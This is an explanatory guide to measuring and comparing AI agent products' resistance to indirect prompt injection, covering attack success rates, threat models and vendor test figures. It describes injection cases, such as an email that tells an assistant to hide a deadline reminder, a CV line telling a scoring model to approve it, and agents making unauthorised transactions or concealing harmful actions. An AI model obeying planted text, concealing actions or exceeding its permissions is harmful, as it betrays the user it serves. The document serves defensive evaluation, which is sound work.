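# How to compare AI agent products on resistance to indirect prompt injection

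## Agent products, injected instructions and attack success rates

An AI agent is software that runs a language model in a loop to carry out a task for a user. The model writes text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a web page or sending a message, then feeds the results back to the model for the next step. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines agents similarly.

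Much of the text that the loop returns to the agent was written by neither the user nor the vendor. Anyone who can add to that text, by sending an email or publishing a page, can try to make the agent act against its user, which is called indirect prompt injection. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved (reported in Fortune, 2025). Buyers and developers therefore need to know how often attacks on a given product succeed, and whether they succeed more often than attacks on its rival. This is usually reported as a percentage called the attack success rate.

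### An email summary

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. The model issues a command to open the inbox, and the surrounding software fetches twelve messages and adds them to the model's input. One looks like a marketing circular but contains instructions for the assistant to mark another message, a reminder of a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary.

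In its next step, the model may treat the circular as another message to summarise, and the user gets twelve lines, one of them about an odd piece of marketing. Or it may write the command that marks the reminder as read. The software then runs the command, the summary omits the reminder, and the user misses the deadline. Nothing crashes, so the user would have to open the inbox to find out that anything had gone wrong.

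Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, used a scenario very like this one in a public attack competition. For most of their scenarios, they counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and did not mention it in its reply. They included the second condition because users tend to look only at the final response. Most agents keep a log of their actions, but the logs are too long and tangled for people to check in practice.

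The planted passage is the payload. The channel that carried it, here an email, is the injection surface.

### Why planted text can work as an instruction

A person reading that inbox would know that the request for a summary and the circular came from different people, but the model has less information to tell them apart. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a single stream of tokens, which are words and word fragments. The stream contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the retrieved emails and the model's own earlier reasoning. Developers divide it with role tags, which label one stretch as the user's and another as the output of a tool. The tags also set an order of priority, in which the developer's text outranks the user's, and the model should use tool output as information without following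 instructions in it. But the tags are themselves part of the input, and the model follows them only to the extent that it has been trained to.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a website expects data. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by passing the visitor's entry to the database in a form it can never run as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, because all they do is predict the next token from the text so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter thinks of the CV as data and the scoring rule as an instruction, but the model receives both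 as text. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and should aim to reduce its likelihood and impact.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model might still resist. It may treat the passage as having no authority because it came from a tool, whatever the wording. Or it may match the passage to a kind of attack that appeared in its training. In the email episode, both lead to the same correct summary. Only the first would also work on a circular worded in a way nobody had tried before, but a test made up of familiar payloads gives both the same score.

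The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and researchers at first assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks by someone other than the user. Companies had just begun to connect language models to search engines, email and code editors. Greshake and colleagues argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so that processing a retrieved document comes close to running a stranger's program. An attacker might put malicious instructions on a public web page that a search could retrieve, hide them in a code repository from which programmers import, or email them to someone whose assistant reads the mail. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion engines and on their own applications built on GPT-4. Text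 that was invisible to the person viewing a page could still steer Bing Chat. These qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack worked on real products, but they can't be used to rank products by how often it works.

### Indirect injection, direct injection and jailbreaks

NIST sorts attacks by who carries them out. In a direct attack, the attacker is the system's main user. Direct prompt injection is a direct attack in which the user adds instructions meant to override more trusted ones, such as the developer's. A jailbreak is a direct attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's output, such as its refusal to help with something dangerous. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who controls a resource the system will read, and the user is often the victim.

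People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, complained of hearing the term used for jailbreaking. In the definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, Willison describes prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside the model. These overlap with NIST's definitions but don't quite match them. NIST also points out that a third party can use a jailbreaking technique in an indirect attack.

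An indirect injection test measures how well a product protects its user from other people. In a jailbreak test the user is the attacker and the product has to protect others, so a good result on one test is weak evidence about the other. Results for direct and indirect injection can also differ. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the GPT-5.6 Sol model a failure rate of about 0.05% on direct attacks and 3.77% on indirect ones. The two figures come from different sets of attacks, so their ratio means little, but a buyer who saw only the first would have the wrong idea of the risk from email.

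### Model, harness, safeguard, product

The model is the language model that determines what the agent says and does next. The harness, which some papers call the scaffold, is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and enforces permissions. A safeguard is a protection added to the model, such as a filter on incoming content or a check before an action runs. The agent product is what a customer uses, which combines the model, harness and safeguards with the vendor's default settings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, uses similar layers and lists external tools as a separate layer.

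Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows why the definition of an agent product should include its default settings. A Claude model decides what to do, and the harness opens files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. The tool can ask the programmer for permission before it runs a command. A setting called Auto Mode replaces those requests with an automatic safety check, and it has been the default since mid-August 2026, according to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026). Customers who kept the default settings therefore got a different product that month, whether or not the model had changed.

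A browser agent has the same parts but a much larger injection surface. ChatGPT Atlas, the browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025, can act on the pages a user visits, so injected instructions may come from anywhere on the web. According to Fortune, security researchers showed soon after the launch that a few words in a shared document could change the agent's behavior. How much damage an injection does depends on the agent's permissions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same injection may do little in a confined agent but leak data from one with wide access to files and stored passwords. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials.

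### Counting successes

Suppose a tester builds 20 scenarios. A scenario is a test situation with a user task, an environment, a place for the payload and a harmful action to watch for. The email episode would be one scenario. The tester writes a payload for each scenario and runs it ten times, because the same model can behave differently on the same input. Each run is one attempt, for a total of 200. After each attempt, a judge, which may be a rule, a program, a person or another model, determines whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Suppose the judge finds six successes.

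The attack success rate, or ASR, is then 6 out of 200 attempts, or 3%. If four of the six successes fell in one scenario and two in another, the attacker got through at least once in 2 of 20 scenarios, a success rate within ten attempts of 10%. Both figures are correct, and people call both the attack success rate. The gap can be far wider. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attackers succeeded against the model Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%).

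Neither figure means much without a threat model, which describes what attackers control, know and want, and what resources they have. Participants in that competition could read the whole conversation before writing a payload, which real attackers can rarely do.

Utility is how often the agent completes the user's legitimate task. An assistant that refused to open any email would have an ASR of zero, but it would fail every task that requires reading email. If the agent in the example completes 18 of the 20 tasks when there is no payload and 15 when there is one, its utility is 90% in normal use and 75% under attack.

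A confidence interval shows how far chance may have moved a measured rate. Testers usually give the 95% interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test. For 6 successes in 200 attempts (3%), the interval runs from roughly 1.4% to 6.4%. For a rival product with 10 successes in 200 (5%), it runs from about 2.7% to 9.0%. A difference of that size could easily be luck. The calculation treats all 200 attempts as independent, but ten runs of one payload are not, so the real uncertainty is larger. Larger tests give narrower intervals. Dziemian and colleagues, whose study covered more than 270,000 attempts in all, put the ASR for agents that call software tools at 4.82%, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%.

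### Who publishes comparisons, and who uses them

The most closely watched figures come from the system cards that vendors publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, which means the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Anthropic reported gains in coding, computer use and browser use in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, and in a September card it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark.

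Academic groups have built benchmarks that anyone can run. AgentDojo tests whether data returned by tools can hijack an agent, InjecAgent sorts attacks by the harm they do, and WASP and OS-Harm test agents that operate a computer. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the competition already mentioned, belongs to the security firm Gray Swan. The UK's AI Security Institute helped design its scenarios, and both the institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation receive the full data. Other security firms publish their own rankings. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, for example, ranks models using office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio.

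These publishers have different incentives. A vendor looks good when the ASR is low, while PromptArmor advertises the high success rates of its attacks as the first merit of its benchmark. Neither incentive makes a figure false, but each affects which attacks a tester looks for and when the tester stops. Most of these rankings also compare models rather than the products customers install.

Developers are probably the heaviest users of the results. OpenAI rebuilt the Arena's test to measure GPT-Red, the automated attacker it uses to train its models, and the laboratories that took part in the competition receive the attacks on their own models. The results can also help a company choosing an agent decide how much access to give it. NIST describes evaluations as a guide to how far to trust a system and what to let it do. It adds that they measure weakness at one moment and may understate what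 an attacker with more time, money or luck could achieve. David C says buyers should also consider that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Published attack success rates (ASRs) are hard to compare because almost all the conditions behind them can differ. The surface matters a great deal. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 that attackers never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. The attacker matters too. An outside firm that Anthropic commissioned to test Claude Code's Auto Mode ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an ASR of 0.00%, but an attack that the researcher Johann Rehberger then aimed at the same tool succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample,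 as Heaton recounts. Rates for the same model can also differ between tests. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had an ASR of zero across 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test.

Injection tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI dropped two of its older tests from the GPT-6 Astra card because nearly all recent models score close to the maximum on them. The Frontier Model Forum observed in June 2026 that many questions of agent security still have no standard benchmark.

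## Deciding what the comparison should measure

Suppose attackers succeed against one browser agent in 4% of attempts and against another in 6.5%. Calling the first agent safer is a claim about attacks that nobody has run yet, and whether it holds depends on what each percentage estimates.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when ASRs support such a claim. Its examples are jailbreaks, but the argument is meant to apply to attack tests in general. It begins with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. The researchers use those rates to estimate survival in a wider population of patients. If they had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, the comparison would have been invalid however many patients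 they enrolled, because the two rates estimate different things. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people who compare ASRs often make this mistake.

### What an attack success rate estimates

In their framework, an ASR estimates a probability, and the tester defines that probability by making four choices:

- the success criteria, meaning the exact rule for what counts as a successful attack
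- the goals, meaning which harmful outcomes the attacker pursues and in what proportions
- the conditions, meaning what the attacker can do, knows and can spend
- the aggregation, meaning how the results of single attempts combine into one result per goal

They call the criteria, goals and conditions together a "probabilistic threat model", which is broader than the usual security sense of a threat model.

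A comparison of two attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful if it meets two requirements. The probabilities that the ASRs estimate must be worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Each test must also measure its own probability accurately, which they call measurement validity. Confidence intervals don't show whether either requirement is met, because they account only for random variation.

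Comparisons can go badly wrong when success rates are aggregated differently. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported that its new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older method on 31%. But the newer method had 392 tries at each request, while the older one was scored on a single reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so we can't tell from these two rates whether the newer method is better.

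Giving an attack more tries can greatly raise its measured success rate. In a large comparison, Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries, but gave the baseline, the plain request with no jailbreak, only one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries as well, under one setting of Llama 2 7B Chat, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but repeating the plain requests removed most of the elaborate methods' apparent advantage.

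A comparison can also lose validity when its test requests don't break the rules they are meant to break. Chu and colleagues reported an ASR above 80% for requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that the rules plainly allowed. A model that answered all ten would have an ASR of 100% in that category, even though only one request was a clear violation. Errors by the judge can also distort a comparison, especially when the judge errs more often on one product than on another.

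### From jailbreaks to injected instructions

The framework also applies to indirect injection, with some changes. In a jailbreak test, the goal is a single harmful request, while an injection test needs a scenario that combines a user's task, a place for the payload, and a harmful action. The tester has to decide how many scenarios involve email versus web pages, and how many end in a leaked file versus an unwanted payment.

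The analogy with medicine is weaker here because there is no fixed population of injection attacks to sample, as there is of patients before a trial. Attackers choose their targets after seeing what the products can do. Any mix of scenarios is therefore a judgement about which attacks matter, which is tolerable in a comparison if every product faces the same mix and the tester publishes it. Equal weighting is also a judgement. For example, the Gray Swan benchmark uses attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and OpenAI averages its results on the benchmark across harmful behaviours. One kind of data theft therefore counts as much as one kind of unauthorised payment, though a bank might not weight them equally.

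An injection also does nothing until the agent reads it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a browser test whose 129 scenarios Anthropic selected so that the agent always sees the attack. This sensibly avoids wasted attempts, but the resulting ASR is the chance of harm once the agent has seen a payload. A user's chance of harm in a week of browsing also depends on how often the agent sees one, and such a test gives a product no credit for opening fewer unfamiliar pages.

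Agents sometimes take harmful actions with no attacker present. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Without a policy on when to ask the user for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, and GPT-6 Astra in 6.8%. OpenAI designed these tests to be hard, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show why an injection test needs control runs, in which the agent does the same task with the payload removed. If an agent buys the wrong item in 5% of control runs, a tester who attributes every wrong purchase to the injection will count some of the agent's own mistakes as successful attacks.

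### A threat model for one browser agent

A phrase such as "malicious web content" leaves almost all of the threat model unspecified. The table below gives a fuller threat model and matching success rule for an imaginary company whose staff use a browser agent to buy office supplies.

| Item | What the tester writes down |
|---|---|
| Product | The browser agent with its default settings, signed in to the user's work email and to one online shop |
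| User's task | Compare three listings in the shop and put the cheapest suitable item in the basket |
| What the attacker controls | The description in one of the three listings |
| What the attacker does not control | The other listings, the user's request, the developer's instructions, the user's computer |
| What the attacker knows | Which agent product the company uses and the general kind of task, but not the wording of the request or anything the agent writes |
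| What the attacker wants | An order that the user did not ask for, or text from the user's mailbox sent to an outside address |
| What the attacker can spend | 15 attempts per scenario within one week, and a copy of the product to practise on |
| What counts as success | The test shop records the order, or the test mail server records the message, whether or not the agent tells the user |
| What does not count | The agent mentions the odd listing, abandons the task, or asks the user before acting |

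Several rows could reasonably have been set differently, and each change would affect the ASR. For example, participants in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues could read the whole conversation, which this attacker can't. In Anthropic's adaptive tests, where attackers revise their payloads in response to the model, the attacker can refine attacks directly against the test scenarios, with many attempts at each. Anthropic calls this deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up and risk detection each time they try. A permissive threat model is useful for finding weaknesses, but it will usually give a higher ASR than a restrictive one, so vendors that test this way will look worse than those that don't.

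The success row matters just as much. Dziemian and colleagues mostly counted an attack as successful only if the agent also concealed the harmful action from the user. The buyer in the table doesn't require concealment, because an unwanted order costs money even if the agent discloses it. Scoring the same attempts under both rules would produce two different success rates.

The result in the last row depends on the user, because an agent that asks before every purchase resists the attack only if the user reads the question and says no. A company whose staff approve everything might prefer to count a request for approval as a partial failure and report it separately.

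The attacker in the table also has two quite different goals. A product could be good at refusing stray orders but bad at protecting the mailbox, and a single combined rate would hide that. Unless the buyer cares equally about both, the tester should report a separate rate for each.

### What four vendors disclosed in spring 2026

Vendors rarely publish this much detail with their figures, and the details they do publish rarely match. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared the prompt injection disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that no two matched.

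Anthropic's most alarming figure was for Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser, where professional attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts. Anthropic repeats the figure in its Opus 5 card, so the test conditions are easy to check. The attackers tried ten times in each of 129 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 81 scenarios. The model had extended thinking on, which lets it reason at length before acting, and ran without the safeguards customers get. With thinking off, the attack success rate was 17.8%, so "Opus 4.8 in a browser" can refer to two quite different rates.

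OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better. The test covered only connectors, which link the model to outside services, and used attacks that OpenAI already knew about. Google said Gemini 3's resistance had improved but published no rate. Meta reported that its LlamaFirewall safeguards cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, but this result doesn't give the rate for any finished product.

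Subtracting GPT-5.5's score of 0.963 from 1 gives a failure rate of 3.7%, which is in the same unit as Opus 4.8's figure. The two rates still don't show that GPT-5.5 was more than eight times as robust, because the tests used different scenarios, surfaces and attackers. Anthropic's attackers were people trying to find something that worked, while OpenAI's test replayed attacks from a list.

The next model's results showed how little a score on known attacks reveals about newer ones. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on connectors in OpenAI's June 2026 card. In July, Anthropic reported that the same model had failed on Gray Swan's benchmark 20.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 attempts. Both results can be right, and OpenAI had already disclosed the limits of its test in the earlier GPT-5.2 card, where it described the test as a measure of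 robustness to known attacks.

Two other results are also close to 3.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol had an ASR of 3.77% on indirect attacks, and Opus 5 had an ASR of 3.70% in Anthropic's browser test, without safeguards and with thinking on. The three figures come from different tests, and the apparent near tie among GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 is a coincidence.

The vendor figures do support narrower comparisons. GPT-5.4-thinking scored 0.998 on connectors and GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, so if OpenAI left the test unchanged, the drop is evidence that GPT-5.5 resisted those attacks less well. Anthropic ran Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 through the same browser test for the Opus 5 card, and the fall from 31.5% to 3.70% is good evidence of improvement on that test. These comparisons don't help a buyer choose between vendors. For products with no published rate, VentureBeat advises buyers to assume that nobody has tested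 the surface, which seems right. A missing rate isn't evidence that a product is weak, but a vendor shouldn't gain from leaving it out.

### Success within k attempts

Even when two tests match in everything else, the rate of success within k attempts depends on the choice of k. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, and a headline could cite any of these figures.

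The arithmetic is simple for a single scenario. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to work, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 5% and k at 15, this is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%.

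Now take two products with the same average. Product A fails 5% of the time in every scenario. Product B fails 50% of the time in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest. Over many single attempts, both have an ASR of 5%. With more attempts, they come apart:

| Attempts allowed | Scenarios where A fails at least once | Scenarios where B fails at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% |
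| 15 | 54% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 10% |

An attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed against A almost anywhere. Against B, the same attacker will succeed quickly in a few places and never in the others.

That doesn't make B the better product for everyone. If B's weak scenarios all involve shared calendars, a company that doesn't need shared calendars can switch the feature off and use a product that had no failures in the remaining scenarios. A company whose staff rely on shared calendars would face a 50% failure rate on the first attempt. A single number can't show this difference, so a tester should publish the results for each scenario as well as the average.

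A similar contrast appears in real data. Chouldechova and colleagues ran the same harmful requests under 49 settings that control how varied a model's replies are. The average success rate on one try stayed near 20% under nearly all of them, but success within 49 tries rose as the replies became more varied. With more varied replies, many requests that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success, while others became less likely to succeed. These changes roughly canceled out in the single-try average, but a small chance of success on each try adds up to a much larger chance over 49 tries.

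The formula also gives a quick check on how evenly a product's failures are spread across scenarios. If every scenario had the same chance of failure, the formula would predict the failure rate within k attempts from the average single-attempt rate. The next table shows this calculation for several published results, including the test of Claude Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface that VentureBeat reported.

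| Model and test | Average rate per attempt | k | Prediction if failures were evenly spread | Published rate within k | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
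| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% | Anthropic |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% | Anthropic |

The published rate is below the prediction every time. It can't be higher if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed within a scenario. Extra attempts add little in a scenario where the attacker would have succeeded anyway, so the more that successful attacks cluster in a few scenarios, the lower the success rate within k attempts. An adaptive attacker learns from failed attempts, which breaks the assumption of independence, so the predictions for adaptive tests are only a rough guide. The gaps are still large, and Opus 4.5 appears to have had some scenarios in which attackers succeeded often and others in which a hundred attempts all failed.

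This is why applying the formula to a published average single-attempt rate is not a reliable way to estimate the rate within k attempts. For Opus 5 in the browser, it would have overstated the k-attempt rate more than threefold.

### Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026

The comparison between vendors in the Opus 5 card comes much closer to meeting the two requirements. Gray Swan's benchmark tested models from several companies against the same 1,130 attacks, across 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. Anthropic defines the reported rate as the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack after k attempts, with k set at 1, 10 and 15. OpenAI, which published results from a later version of the benchmark in September, defines its rate slightly more explicitly as the probability of at least one success within k attempts, averaged across behaviours. Neither company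 specifies beside its figures whether the k attempts repeat one payload or use different ones, which an outsider would need to know to reproduce the result.

| | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.2% | 3.1% | about 15 |
| Within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 20.0% | 10 |
| Within 15, if failures were evenly spread | 3.0% | 38% | about 13 |

Anthropic writes that Sol was 10 times as likely as Opus 5 to be successfully attacked, which is the ratio when an attacker gets up to 15 attempts. With one attempt, Sol was about 15 times as likely, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 12 to 21 because Opus 5's rate of 0.2% is rounded.

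The ratio shrinks partly because the rate within k attempts can't exceed 100%, so the higher rate slows down first as k grows. That alone would have brought the ratio down to about 13. The rest of the fall suggests that Sol's failures were more concentrated in particular scenarios than Opus 5's. But the gap grew from 2.9 to 18 percentage points. Someone who wanted to make the difference look large could accurately quote either the ratio for one attempt or the gap for 15 attempts.

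Whether a buyer should use the single-attempt or repeated-attempt success rate depends on the attacker. Suppose someone plants a payload on a public page and 100,000 agents read it once each. At the benchmark rates, the attack would succeed on average against about 200 agents if they all ran Opus 5 and about 3,100 if they all ran Sol. The single-attempt rate fits this case because the attacker doesn't care which users fall victim. A competitor who sends 15 emails to one finance director needs only one to succeed, and the chance of that is closer to 2% for Opus 5 and 20% for Sol.

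Anthropic also points out that one attempt against Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts against Opus 5 (2.0%). Although this mixes two values of k and so resembles the survival-rate mistake, the mismatch favours Sol, because an attacker with 15 attempts can't do worse than the same attacker with one. Sol still does worse. A mismatch is acceptable when we know which side it favours and the conclusion holds despite it. The same applies to safeguards in this test, since Anthropic tested its own models without them and the rival models may have had some.

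Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quoted these results and commented that preventing injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The 28 scenarios are also specific cases. There is strong evidence that Opus 5 resisted attacks better than Sol on this benchmark, but weaker evidence that it would do so as a browser agent, because the benchmark doesn't cover browsing.

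The numbers also aren't comparable across versions of the benchmark. In September, OpenAI reported that Sol had failed 27.0% of the time within 15 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra 8.5%, on a version with 1,810 attacks, some of them from a later round of the competition. Sol's rate had risen from 20.0% to 27.0%, although the firm that built the benchmark, the model's name and k had all stayed the same. It would therefore be a mistake to compare Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0%, even though both are Gray Swan results. The comparison of Astra with Sol within OpenAI's card is more reliable. These models are no longer the vendors' latest, however, as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November.

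### Choices to fix in writing before testing

A tester who chooses the measure after seeing the results can often choose which product wins. In Anthropic's test of agents that operate a graphical interface, Opus 4.8 without safeguards had an attack success rate of 7.14% with thinking on and 6.21% with it off, so it appeared slightly less robust with thinking on. The order reverses if the measure is the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, which was 7 of 14 with thinking on and 9 of 14 with it off. These differences are small enough to be chance, but a vendor that preferred one setting could have cited, in good faith, whichever measure favored it.

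Before the first attempt, the tester should therefore write down the threat model and settle the following:

- The claim that the test is meant to support, in one sentence. For example: "Under this threat model, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds in a smaller share of scenarios against product A than against product B."
- The list of scenarios, how much each one counts towards the average, and which harmful actions get a rate of their own.
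- The main measure, the value of k, and the reason for that value. If k is 15, someone should be able to say why this attacker gets 15 attempts and not 3 or 200.
- Whether an attempt repeats the same payload or uses a new one, and whether testing continues after a success. Stopping at the first success cuts short the scenarios where the product is weakest, which pulls down its ASR per attempt.
- How to score awkward outcomes, such as a crash, a half-finished action, a refusal to start the task, or a harmful action that the user approved.
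- How many control runs to make without a payload. These give the rate of unprompted harmful actions, and they also measure utility in normal use.
- What to record. Chouldechova and colleagues found that faulty comparisons often can't be repaired afterwards unless the testers logged their data in fine detail, and they had to run new experiments for their own case study. A record of every attempt, with its scenario, payload and outcome, lets a reader with a different attacker in mind work out the rate for another k.

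## Separating the harness from the model

After fixing the threat model and the measure, the tester has to decide what to test. A model's attack success rate can change a great deal once a vendor builds a product around it, so a difference between two products may come from the models, from the harnesses and safeguards, or from how a particular model and harness work together. Only some comparisons need to separate these causes.

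### How a harness changes the result

In the email episode at the start, the harness could have changed the outcome when it fetched the messages, when it passed them to the model or when it ran the model's command.

The harness decides, for instance, how to label the text it passes to the model. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran 169 attacks against five models in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people host on their own machines. Fifteen of the attacks arrived through group chats, and all fifteen succeeded with all five models. By email, the success rate was between 2% and 20%. Zhao and colleagues traced the group-chat result partly to OpenClaw's code, which gave every group message the same role tag as the owner's requests but tagged emails and files as tool output. Anyone in the group could therefore write to the model with the owner's apparent authority.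 The group messages were also worded differently from the other attacks and addressed the agent directly, so the tag may not explain the whole gap. Sending the same messages under the tool-output tag would show how much of the gap it explains.

The flaw also made the models look more alike than they were. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 of the 169 cases (10.7%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 50 (29.6%), less than three times as many. Without the group chats, the counts are 3 and 35 out of 154, a nearly twelvefold difference. The second comparison is more useful for choosing a model to run in a different harness, but anyone installing OpenClaw as it was then would also need to know about the group chats.

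A harness can also add warnings to incoming text, rewrite it or filter it. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested several such changes on five models working through a command line. It used 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which unprotected agents had done especially badly, so the attack success rates are high.

| Change to the harness | Average ASR per attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
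| A reminder, after every tool result, to follow only the user's task | 14.3% |
| Markers showing where each text came from, with a short warning | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing incoming text to remove anything phrased as a command | 41.9% |
| A filter model, Qwen Guard, that blocks suspicious text | 43.8% |
| A filter model, Llama Guard, that blocks suspicious text | 44.0% |

Not every model ran the same tasks under every change, so small differences in the table mean little. The reminder's effect is far too large to dismiss for that reason, and adding the reminder required no change to any model. The changes affected models differently. Paraphrasing made attacks slightly more successful on two of the five models. The reminder raised the share of user tasks that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed by 42 percentage points but lowered it by 17 points for Gemma 3 12B.

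Agents also differ in their tools. An agent that can't send email can't forward the user's mailbox, even if an attacker has fully persuaded the model. Limits on time and money can also make an agent look safe, by stopping it before it reaches the payload. In INFUSE's main results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest attack success rate of 19 models, at 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness because a spending cap cut its runs short.

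The harness can also ask the user for permission or refuse to run a command after the model has decided to act. Zhao and colleagues added a filter on incoming text and a check on each tool call, which could allow the call, block it or send it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the ASR fell from 27.2% to zero, and the check interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. But they had written some of its rules for the specific resources that their attacks targeted, and they don't claim that it would protect against other attacks. They also counted every call sent for review as stopped, though a user might have approved some of them.

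Checks of this kind can fail badly in a harness they weren't designed for. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent, a system that restricts an agent to the tool calls its task requires, to an agent that writes free-form commands. The adapted version did not clearly reduce ASR for any of five models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the rate rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. Of the four models with utility figures, three completed 64% to 75% fewer tasks. These results apply to the adaptation and may not hold for Progent in its original setting.

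### Safeguards, thinking and the API

The largest published effect of safeguards on a commercial model comes from Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 4.8, the source of the 31.5% figure discussed earlier. VentureBeat also reported the test's rates with the safeguards that Anthropic's browser customers get turned on.

| Opus 4.8 in the browser, ASR per attempt | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
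| Without safeguards | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| With safeguards | 0.5% | 0% |

Each cell covers 1,290 attempts, so with thinking on, the safeguards cut successful attacks from about 406 to six or seven. They helped less in a coding environment, where the attack success rate for single attempts fell from 7.03% to 2.09%.

Without safeguards, the model was considerably easier to attack in the browser with thinking on, even though reasoning before acting gives a model more opportunity to notice that something is wrong. The effect doesn't seem to be general. When Opus 4.8 operated a graphical interface, attack success rates were almost the same with thinking on and off. With safeguards on, the browser gap is only six or seven successful attacks, which could all have come from one weak scenario. It makes sense to test the setting that customers will use, or both settings if they can switch between them.

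The 0.5% applies to two products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork. Companies can also use the same model through Anthropic's API, which lets developers send text to a model from their own software, but the API doesn't include the browser safeguards. The 0.5% therefore doesn't apply to a browser agent that a company builds on the API. The 31.5% is a better starting point, but it also comes from Anthropic's test harness, and the company's own harness could do better or worse.

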